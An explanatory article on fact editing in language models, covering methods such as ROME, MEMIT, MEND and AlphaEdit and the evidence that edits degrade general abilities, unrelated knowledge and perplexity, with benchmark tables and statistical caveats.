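# Side effects of editing facts in language models: damage to general abilities and unrelated knowledge

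## What a fact edit changes and what counts as a side effect

Fact editing, also called knowledge editing or model editing, changes one fact stored in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and it learns facts from the large amounts of writing it is trained on. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it continues with "Seattle". Some of what it learns is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date, as when a country gets a new prime minister. Retraining a large model to correct these errors is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that compute a small, targeted change instead. Under the usual definition of the task, which comes from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), the edited model should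 give a new answer to one question and to rephrasings of it, and all its other predictions should stay the same.

That last condition is hard to meet because a model does not store each fact in a separate place. It uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for many facts, as well as for grammar and reasoning, so changing them to edit one fact can also alter the rest. These unwanted changes are the side effects of editing.

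### One edit from start to finish

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Gazi University, headquartered in, Ankara). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. One edit in a standard test set changes Ankara to Glasgow in this triple. The editing method takes the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and the new object, and returns a changed model. A tester then checks whether the changed model answers "Glasgow" to that prompt and to other wordings of it, and whether it still places the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara.

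Many editing methods change the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of layers, each with an attention part that moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and have the form of a lookup table. In their account, each neuron has a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and a value, which raises the probability of certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key.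 *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer similarly, as a sum of value vectors weighted by activations.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which applies the same picture to whole vectors. The key is the vector that enters the second matrix when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. In the Gazi University example, the key identifies the university and the value carries what the model has stored about it.

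The edit has three steps. First, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after a number of random openings and averages the resulting keys, which gives k*. Second, it searches by gradient descent for an output vector v* that would make the model say "Glasgow". A second term in this search penalises changes in how the model completes "Gazi University is a", so that the university remains a university. No weight has changed yet. Third, ROME rewrites the second matrix so that k* now produces v*:

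W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the matrix before the edit and W' is the matrix after it. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys k produced when the model processes ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The column v* − Wk* is the desired output minus the layer's current output. Multiplying it by the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The denominator is a number that scales the change. Multiplying both sides by k* cancels the denominator and leaves W'k* = v*, so the new association holds exactly.

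The formula solves a least-squares problem. Suppose training has left W as the best linear fit between the old keys K and the old values V. ROME computes the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*. The solution must differ from W by some column times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the constraint then fixes the column. C steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. But the method minimises the total error over old keys without holding the error for any one key at zero, so the output for another subject can still shift.

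ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many together. It drops the exact constraint and adds the new facts to the sum of squares. With n old pairs of keys kᵢ and values mᵢ, and u new pairs, it chooses the Ŵ that minimises

Σᵢ₌₁…ₙ ‖Ŵkᵢ − mᵢ‖² + Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁…ₙ₊ᵤ ‖Ŵkᵢ − mᵢ‖²

and the change to the weights comes out as

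Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys. R holds the differences between the new values and the old weights' outputs for those keys. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ, where λ sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones; a typical value is 15,000. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, preserving old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the edited weights to match the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT can accept a small mismatch if that lowers the total error.

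### Families of editors

The oldest approach is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the new fact until it gives the new answer. With a single example, the model easily overfits. Some versions therefore cap how far any weight may move, and others use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Fine-tuning was long considered a weak baseline. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of that reputation to the practice of training on each fact to convergence before moving to the next. When they instead passed repeatedly over all 1,000 facts, one variant's edit success on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 rose from 75–80% to above 99% on both of their test sets. Larger mini-batches then reduced the harm to general abilities. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because the improved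 procedure needs to keep all the earlier edits and train on them again.

A meta-learned editor is a second network trained to predict the weight change. De Cao and colleagues built an early one, KnowledgeEditor, which learns to change one answer while keeping the model's output probabilities for other inputs close to the originals. On question answering, a version that instead limited the size of the weight change preserved only 47% of the other answers, against 99% for the full method, so even a small weight change can alter a model's behaviour substantially. MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) presented in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use. For each token, this gradient is the product of two vectors. MEND's small networks transform these vectors rather than the full matrix, which keeps the method practical for models with over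 10 billion parameters. Its training rewards correct answers to rephrased questions and penalises changed predictions on randomly chosen inputs. Because MEND learns this protection from examples, it may not extend to prompts unlike them.

Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, first pick the layers that seem to store a fact, usually by causal tracing. The experimenter runs the model normally, runs it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then repeats the noisy run with one internal state restored to its clean value. If the right answer comes back, that state matters for recalling the fact. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Tracing may not help much with editing, though. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that tracing results give no insight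 into which feed-forward layer is best to edit when replacing a fact. Yang and colleagues could insert facts by fine-tuning almost any layer, although the harm to other abilities varied by layer.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a later method in this family, preserves existing outputs more strictly. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. If the equality held exactly, no edit would change the layer's output for those keys. In practice it is approximate, because the method treats directions that these keys barely use as unused. It also covers only what the sample represents.

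Memory-based and added-parameter methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps the edits in a list. For each new prompt, a classifier estimates whether any stored edit applies. If the best match scores at least 0.5, a small separate model answers with that edit as additional input; otherwise the original model answers. Side effects in such a system come from misrouted prompts rather than damaged weights. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives: GRACE stores edits in a codebook attached to one layer, T-Patcher adds neurons that respond to particular mistakes, and IKE places the new fact and some demonstrations in the prompt.

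### Single, batch and sequential editing

In single editing, the experimenter changes one fact in an unedited model, runs the tests and restores the original weights before the next edit. Batch editing writes many facts in one update. Sequential editing applies one update after another to the same model without restoring the weights in between.

A result is hard to interpret without knowing this setting and the number of edits. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports ROME's scores on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. After one edit, ROME scored 0.96 for edit success and 0.98 for locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. The scores fell to 0.80 and 0.77 after 10 sequential edits, to 0.13 and 0.07 after 100, and to zero for both after 1,000.

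Editing many facts in one batch can do much less damage than editing them one after another. In the MEMIT experiments, writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 26.6%, while applying ROME 10,000 times in a row lowered it to 0.9%. Those two runs differ in method as well as setting, but MEMIT also does worse when it writes facts one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT's neighbourhood score declined continuously over a sequence of edits to GPT-J, drawn from a set of 2,000.

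### Two datasets and three scores

Most experiments draw their edits from CounterFact or zsRE. Meng and colleagues made CounterFact for the ROME study. It has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert, such as that Gazi University is based in Glasgow. They chose falsehoods because a model cannot have learnt them in training, and because the new object (Glasgow) usually starts out much less probable than the true one (Ankara), which makes the test harder. Each record also has two paraphrases, ten neighbourhood prompts and some openings for the model to continue in free text. A neighbourhood prompt is about another subject with the same relation and the same original object, which for Gazi University means another organisation based in Ankara.

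The second dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is an older set of questions and answers. De Cao and colleagues adapted it for editing, partly because it includes human paraphrases, and re-split it into 244,173 training and 27,644 validation examples. In the version the ROME study used, the edits are true facts. One example is that the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service in 1958. That edit should not affect the model's answer to a randomly chosen question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike.

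Three scores are standard for evaluating edits. Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Paraphrase generalisation measures how often the model gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the share of chosen prompts outside the edit's scope whose answers stay the same.

Papers compute edit success and locality scores in different ways. On zsRE, the model's top answer usually has to be correct. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one, and a neighbourhood prompt passes if the old object is still more probable. Even before any edit, GPT-2 XL scored only 78.1% on neighbourhood prompts. After single ROME edits it scored 75.4%, with 100% edit success and 96.4% paraphrase generalisation. Plain fine-tuning also reached 100% edit success, but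 its neighbourhood score was 40.4%. Locality scores depend heavily on which prompts the tester picks, and they can miss serious damage.

### Edit scope and the kinds of side effect

Some changes beyond the edited fact are correct. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as all the inputs whose correct answer it affects. In their example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister. The model should then also answer "the UK" when asked where Johnson is prime minister, and should reject the statement that Theresa May holds the office. The scope of several edits is the union of their individual scopes. A side effect is a change in behaviour outside the scope, and a spillover is a side effect on a particular unedited fact.

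An edit can also fail to change something within its scope. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answers to questions that start from Seattle. Hsueh and colleagues count such failures of inference as side effects of editing. They are better described as incomplete edits, because the related answers stayed the same when they should have changed.

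An edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland illustrates the difference between a consequence of the new fact and a side effect. After ROME made the edit in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which is a reasonable consequence of the new location. After constrained fine-tuning, the model described the island as a university campus, which does not follow from the edit. It is less clear whether Gazi University would teach in English if it were in Glasgow, because the false premise does not settle the question. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. Sound tests therefore use only prompts for which the correct answer is clear.

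The side effects that researchers look for are of several kinds:

- Other entities may take on the new answer. When the edit made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL edited with MEND also gave medicine as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan, whom it had earlier described as an astronomer.
- The subject may change in other respects, which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift" in the ROME paper. Told that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the ROME-edited GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.
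- The new object may turn up in unrelated contexts. Hsueh and colleagues give the case of a model that, after an edit moving the Louvre to London, answers "London" where neither the museum nor its location is at issue.
- The text may lose fluency. After the Pierre Curie edit, a model edited with KnowledgeEditor repeated the word "medicine" over and over.
- General ability may fall. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a question-answering model to change one answer, its test accuracy dropped by 4.5% of its original level.
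- Demographic bias may shift. An example would be an edit to one woman's occupation that altered the model's guesses about the occupations of other women.
- Safety behaviour may shift, as it would if a model that used to refuse a dangerous request complied with it after an edit about a company's headquarters.

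## Benchmark scores before and after editing

Side effects can be detected by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, on a model before and after an edit. Almost none of the questions concern the edited fact, so an edit without side effects should leave the score nearly the same. A large drop means the edit has damaged something the model uses for many kinds of text. Locality scores usually cover only short factual prompts, so benchmarks can also reveal damage to abilities those scores leave out, such as arithmetic or summarising a conversation.

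### Four editors and eight tasks

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. The edits came from zsRE, and the editors were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN. KN (Knowledge Neurons) uses gradients to find the feed-forward neurons most closely tied to a fact, then adds scaled word vectors to the values of those neurons.

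In the eight tasks, the models had to solve school mathematics problems, judge whether one sentence follows from another, answer two sets of questions about passages, and choose the best reply in a dialogue. They also had to summarise chats, pick out names in a text, and label short reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained an instruction and a problem but no worked examples.

A single KN edit, which changed less than 1% of the parameters, took the scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. With ROME, the scores fell more slowly, fluctuating from one edit to the next but declining overall as the number of sequential edits grew. Gu and colleagues also tested MEND and MEMIT with single updates containing batches of different sizes. Larger batches gave lower scores in most cases, so one update can harm general ability if it edits enough facts.

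### The overfitting explanation and RECT

To find out why the scores fell, Gu and colleagues measured how far ROME moves the weights of GPT-2 XL. For each weight they computed

δ = |ΔW / W|

which is the size of the change relative to the original value. Averaged over 100 single edits, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix changed by more than 7.7%, and 10% changed by more than 17.1%. Most of the changes were small, but they accumulated. After 15 sequential edits, 72.8% of the weights had moved by more than 7.7% and 52.2% by more than 17.1%.

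They concluded that editors change the weights too much and so overfit. On this account, the update captures accidental features of the few edited examples as well as the new fact, and the model loses ability elsewhere. Their remedy, RECT (from "relative change in weight"), trims the update before adding it to the model. The editor computes ΔW as usual. RECT then ranks the entries by δ, keeps the largest k% unchanged and sets the others to zero:

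ΔW̄ᵢⱼ = ΔWᵢⱼ if δᵢⱼ is among the largest k%, and 0 otherwise

Because the ranking is relative, a large weight keeps its old value unless the edit would change it by a large fraction.

When RECT kept the top 40% of entries in the update, ROME and MEMIT retained over 94% of their edit success and paraphrase generalisation, and their locality improved. Keeping only 20% could remove part of the edit. Keeping a random 40% worked less well, as did compressing the update by principal component analysis. On GPT-2 XL, RECT preserved more of the model's ability in most tasks, including summarisation and question answering. It did not fix the damage to sentiment analysis, and Gu and colleagues left open whether it works for larger numbers of edits.

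These results show that an edit can succeed without most of the small weight changes that usually come with it. They are weaker evidence that overfitting causes the damage. Zeroing part of an update always moves the weights back towards their original values, so some ability would probably return even if the cause were interference between facts that share weights. The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation either, because the editor that De Cao and colleagues built to keep changes small preserved fewer than half of the other answers.

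Other editing methods protect the model's other behaviour as they calculate the update. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for whole passages of text rather than single triples. For each edit, the method draws 20 random examples from a set of general instructions and penalises changes in how the edited layers represent them. The protection depends on how representative those examples are of everything else the model does.

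### Scores over a long sequence of edits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, followed the scores over longer sequences. They applied CounterFact edits one after another and tested the model at intervals up to 1,000 edits. Four benchmarks supplied most of the capability results:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects
- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Gu and colleagues also used
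- BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
- CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations

The editing methods included PMET, a variant of MEMIT that optimises changes to the attention and feed-forward outputs together but uses only the feed-forward changes to update the weights. The table gives selected scores, in per cent, for base LLaMA-2 7B.

| Editor | Sequential edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
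|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 39.3 | 59.1 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 58.6 |
| KN | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

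Up to about 20 edits, ROME and MEMIT did little harm to this model or to Mistral-7B, another open model. Mistral's MMLU score fell from 62.3% to 61.5% after 20 ROME edits. Li and colleagues concluded that most editing methods are suitable for a few dozen edits at most.

Even that limit does not hold for every combination of model and editor. PMET barely affected LLaMA-2's scores after 1,000 edits, but it reduced Mistral-7B's to zero on all four benchmarks after only 20. With KN, by contrast, ten edits ruined LLaMA-2's scores, while Mistral still scored 62.3% on MMLU. The number of edits that is safe for one model is therefore a poor guide to how many are safe for another.

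LLaMA-2's benchmark scores stayed flat through 1,000 MEND edits, although one passage of the paper lists MEND among the editors that degrade a model quickly. But Gu and colleagues saw scores fall as MEND's batches grew. Flat scores do not prove that an editor worked, since an editor that changed nothing would also leave them flat.

Li and colleagues also printed some of the edited models' answers. One GSM8K problem concerns a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited LLaMA-2 gave the correct three-month total of 366. After 50 ROME edits it wrote a fluent but wrong solution ending in 9, and after 50 MEMIT edits it gave 306. After only ten KN edits it repeated fragments such as "in the English". With MEND and PMET, it still answered 366 after 100 edits.

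Li and colleagues applied 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET to LLaMA, Mistral and GPT-2 XL models. The edited models returned an empty string or random characters whatever the input, which they call the "muting effect". Applying the edits sequentially matters, because MEMIT did little harm when it wrote the same number of facts into GPT-J in one batch.

### Scores at the level of guessing

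The chance level, the score a model would get by guessing, is about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five. After 50 ROME edits, LLaMA-2 scored 27.0% on MMLU and 20.3% on CommonsenseQA. Although its MMLU score had fallen by less than half, it was now close to chance, so the model had lost almost all of its measurable ability on the test.

The later fall to zero reflects how these four benchmarks were scored. The model had to write out its answer, and an empty or garbled reply scored zero. Other tests compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers. Even a collapsed model will rank one answer above the others, so its score stays near chance rather than falling to zero. Li and colleagues scored their truthfulness and toxicity tests this way, and some collapsed models even appeared to improve on them.

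Tests that require a worked answer may reveal damage earlier. After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2 had lost 3% of its original MMLU score but 32% of its GSM8K score. Solving a GSM8K mathematics problem takes several steps, any of which can go wrong, and a model is unlikely to guess the final number. These losses do not fit the paper's conclusion that editing affects different abilities about equally.

Small differences in score may also be due to sampling error. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 14% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The apparent gain from 14.4% to 15.3% after one ROME edit is within that range, and so are many of the apparent losses.

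### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also concluded that larger models resist damage better, but the scores they reported for the Pythia models did not improve consistently with size. Pythia is a series of open models trained in the same way at different sizes. After ten ROME edits, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters scored zero on MMLU. The 1-billion-parameter model kept its original 25.5%, and the 2.8-billion model fell from 28.0% to 22.7%. But the two largest models, with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, fell to 1.9% and 2.6%.

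MEMIT left the Pythia models' MMLU scores close to their starting values at every size, even after 100 edits. This is weak evidence that the edits did no damage, because the unedited models scored only between 24% and 28%, close to guessing. The published MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are also identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The Pythia experiments therefore do not show whether larger models are less easily damaged by editing.

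The evidence is also mixed on whether instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, slows the decline. Li and colleagues reported that it does, and the comparison of MEMIT on LLaMA-2 supports their finding. After 100 edits, the GSM8K score had dropped from 20.3% to 18.5% for the instruction-tuned version and from 14.4% to 9.9% for the base version.

On Mistral-7B, whether the base or instruction-tuned version scored higher on MMLU depended on the editing method. After 100 ROME edits, the tuned version scored 18.8% and the base version scored zero. After 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned version scored zero and the base version scored 24.6%. Both nonzero scores were at or below chance. The ROME and PMET results for the tuned LLaMA-2 can't be used for this comparison because they nearly repeat those for the base model and may come from the wrong model.

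### Thousands of edits

Later studies tested many more edits, with conflicting results for the editors that change weights. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) edited up to 10,000 zsRE facts at once in LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K), sentence inference (RTE) and sentiment (SST-2). With thousands of simultaneous edits, MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially lowered scores on all three, even though AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing outputs.

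At 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit was also failing to edit facts reliably. On LLaMA-2, its edit success fell from 94.0% with 1,000 edits to 12.1% with 10,000, and MEMIT's fell from 78.7% to 38.1%.

Liu and colleagues' editor kept nearly all of both models' original ability on the three benchmarks after 10,000 edits. It does not change the models' weights. When a prompt names an edited entity, a small network generates a new internal representation of that entity, and the editor inserts it at one middle layer. Otherwise, the original model runs as usual.

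This design largely explains the stable scores. A mathematics problem or a film review will rarely contain an edited name, so the editor will rarely become active, and the benchmarks measure little of its effect when it does. On other questions about the edited entities, 73.7% of LLaMA-2's answers and 50.4% of Mistral's stayed the same after 10,000 edits, so about half of a model's related answers can change while its general scores hardly move.

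Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found much less damage from large batches of edits. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks: MMLU, two tests of sentence inference, and tests of sentiment, paraphrase and grammar.

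| Model | Unedited | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Dream | 70.5 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 72.0 |

Each number of edits is the size of a single batch of CounterFact facts. Park and Jo also tested a version of the editor that handles multi-token answers better. With it, LLaDA again stayed near its original score, and Dream's lowest average was 68.0, after 500 edits. Plain fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change preserved LLaDA's score equally well, at 76.2 after 500 edits.

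However, diffusion models are not necessarily more robust than left-to-right models. The benchmark comparison did not include any left-to-right models edited with the same facts, and all six tests required only a one-token answer. Liu and colleagues used different models and edits, larger batches and a test of multi-step mathematics. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two studies.

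Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, obtained a similar result with sequential edits by using a model that has a separate memory. LongCat-Flash-Lite looks up a learned vector for each short run of tokens in its input, such as "of Alex", and adds these vectors to its main computation. EngramEdit changes only the looked-up vectors. It first finds the change in the memory's output that would make the model give the new answer, using several wordings of the fact. It then solves for all the vector changes together:

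U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

The rows of U are the changes to the vectors. The matrix A records which wordings use which vectors, and B holds the desired changes in the memory's output. Λ is a diagonal matrix of penalties, which are higher for short and common runs of tokens because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. A changed vector affects an input only if the input contains that vector's run of tokens.

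After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits with EngramEdit, the model retained over 96% of its original mean F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, on six general tasks. The tasks tested the same abilities as Park and Jo's, and the largest loss was on recognising paraphrases. Much of the stability may come from the model's architecture rather than from EngramEdit's equation, since a simpler method that fine-tuned only the vectors at the end of the subject's name also largely preserved mean F1. The simpler method's edits generalised less well to new wordings.

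The test used only 100 examples per task. At 80% accuracy, that gives a standard error of four percentage points, so modest losses could go undetected. Most of the tasks also offer only two choices, so guessing gets about half the answers right. A 4% fall in the mean is therefore a larger percentage fall in accuracy above chance.

### Failures that averages hide

An average over tasks can hide changes that cancel out. When Park and Jo used their improved editor to change facts in Dream to new answers three tokens long, the six-task average rose from 70.5 to 71.5. But accuracy fell from 69% to 62% on one of the sentence-inference tests and rose from 71% to 78% on grammar.

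A more serious problem is that averaging over edits can hide one that makes the model useless. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 single edits on a model that scores 60%, and one of them reduces the score to zero. The average falls by only 0.06 points, far less than the sampling error of any benchmark described here.

Sequential tests would detect the damage from a single especially harmful edit, because the damaged weights carry over to every later test, but they would not show which edit caused it. In tests by Li and colleagues, which used one fixed random seed for the edits, LLaMA-2's MMLU score fell from 44.3% after 100 MEMIT edits to zero after 500. The cause could have been many small changes or one especially harmful edit between the two measurements.

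Running the benchmarks after every edit takes too long. Li and colleagues needed 103 minutes to run MMLU once on LLaMA-2 7B with fast serving software, and 840 minutes without it. At the faster rate, testing 1,000 single edits one after another would take about ten weeks. Searching all of CounterFact for the rare edits that destroy a model therefore requires a much faster test.

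## Perplexity and fluency of edited models

Perplexity gives a test that takes seconds rather than hours. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, the formula is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. The model predicts this text about as well as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens at every step. If an edit cut the last probability from 1/8 to 1/8,000, the perplexity would rise to 40.

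A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and there is no upper limit. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is about 50,000 for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and 32,000 for LLaMA-2. Models with different vocabularies split text differently, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. The useful comparison is between the same model before and after an edit.

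The meaning of a perplexity score also depends on who wrote the text. Tests of edited models normally use human writing, but some studies of generated text use a second model to score the first model's output, which can give misleading results. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a set of generated continuations this way, and one that consisted of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, because repeated text is easy to predict. All the perplexities below were measured by running edited models on existing text.

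### Perplexity as a substitute for benchmarks

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity to search for single edits that ruin a model. The team first built ME-PPL, a set of 10,000 English sentences averaging about 23 words. Half come from OpenWebText and a quarter from C4, both large collections of web pages, and the rest come from Wikipedia, news, books and a multilingual corpus. These proportions are typical of training data. For faster tests, the team made subsets of 1,000 and 50 sentences. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) later used the 50-sentence subset to check for collapse.

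To test whether perplexity could substitute for benchmarks, Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B to produce 23 damaged versions of each. Twenty had perplexities spread between the original value and 1,000, and the other three had values near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The editing method did not matter for this purpose. For example, they made one version of LLaMA-2, with a perplexity of 97, by fine-tuning it on 18 facts in a row.

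All three models were then tested on PIQA, which requires choosing between two solutions to an everyday physical problem; HellaSwag, which requires choosing among four endings to a short description; and LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage. LLaMA-2 was also tested on part of MMLU and on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0. On every test, models with higher perplexity tended to score lower, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The correlation was weaker for Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0, where scores fell to the guessing level early and more damage could not lower them further.

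These 23 versions ranged from nearly intact to completely broken, and a strong correlation over such a wide range is little evidence that perplexity tracks small differences. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for spotting drastic changes, and they set the threshold for collapse at a perplexity of 1,000.

### One ROME edit at a time

Yang and colleagues began their search with GPT-J, using ROME to apply each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measuring the copy's perplexity on the 50 sentences. Most copies had perplexity close to the original model's, but for a few it was extremely high. The 30 copies with the highest perplexity all did badly on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. In a separate example, GPT-J wrote meaningless text after a single edit about Elon Musk acquiring Twitter.

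They then extended the search to three models, two datasets and four editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes. This search took about 43 days on one GPU.

On CounterFact, ROME edits collapsed GPT-2 XL 77 times, GPT-J 85 times and LLaMA-2 21 times. Many of the same edits collapsed both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the 183 collapses came from only 107 different edits. The table shows the model with the highest perplexity in each group, with task scores in per cent.

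| Model | Version | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original | 68.4 | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | After one edit | 179,838 | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GPT-J | Original | 50.3 | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-J | After one edit | 184,391 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Original | 37.3 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | After one edit | 7,751 | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 |

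The edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J predicted ordinary sentences worse than a model that gives every token the same probability, because they assigned high probability to the wrong tokens.

CounterFact has 21,919 records, so the collapse rate was 0.35% for GPT-2 XL (about one edit in 285), 0.39% for GPT-J (one in 258) and 0.10% for LLaMA-2 (one in 1,044). The risk is low for any one edit but grows with the number of edits. If 100 people each made one random CounterFact edit to their own copy of GPT-2 XL, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one copy collapsed.

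The rate also depends heavily on the choice of facts. For the two GPT models, the harmful edits mostly had a single common word as their subject. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 more false facts that resembled the harmful ones, and 469 of them (34%) pushed GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 1,000 when applied one at a time with ROME. People may often want to edit facts about well-known subjects in practice, so the CounterFact rate could understate their risk. With zsRE edits, however, ROME produced no abnormal perplexities in GPT-J.

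In a smaller test on the first 1,000 CounterFact records, single KN edits also frequently caused collapse in the same three models. The ROME result has held up in later work. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, describes a ROME edit that placed China in Antarctica and raised perplexity about 50-fold. Two other edits, chosen as harmless cases, left perplexity almost unchanged.

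### Why averages hid the collapses

Yang and colleagues published these counts after ROME had been in use for about two years. They suggest that earlier studies missed the collapses because those studies tested samples of edits or reported average scores.

The arithmetic supports the second explanation. The original ROME experiments covered 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL, and at the rate above, about 26 of those edits would have collapsed the model. Even if all 26 collapsed models had failed every neighbourhood prompt, they would account for only about 0.3 points of the 2.7-point fall in the average neighbourhood score.

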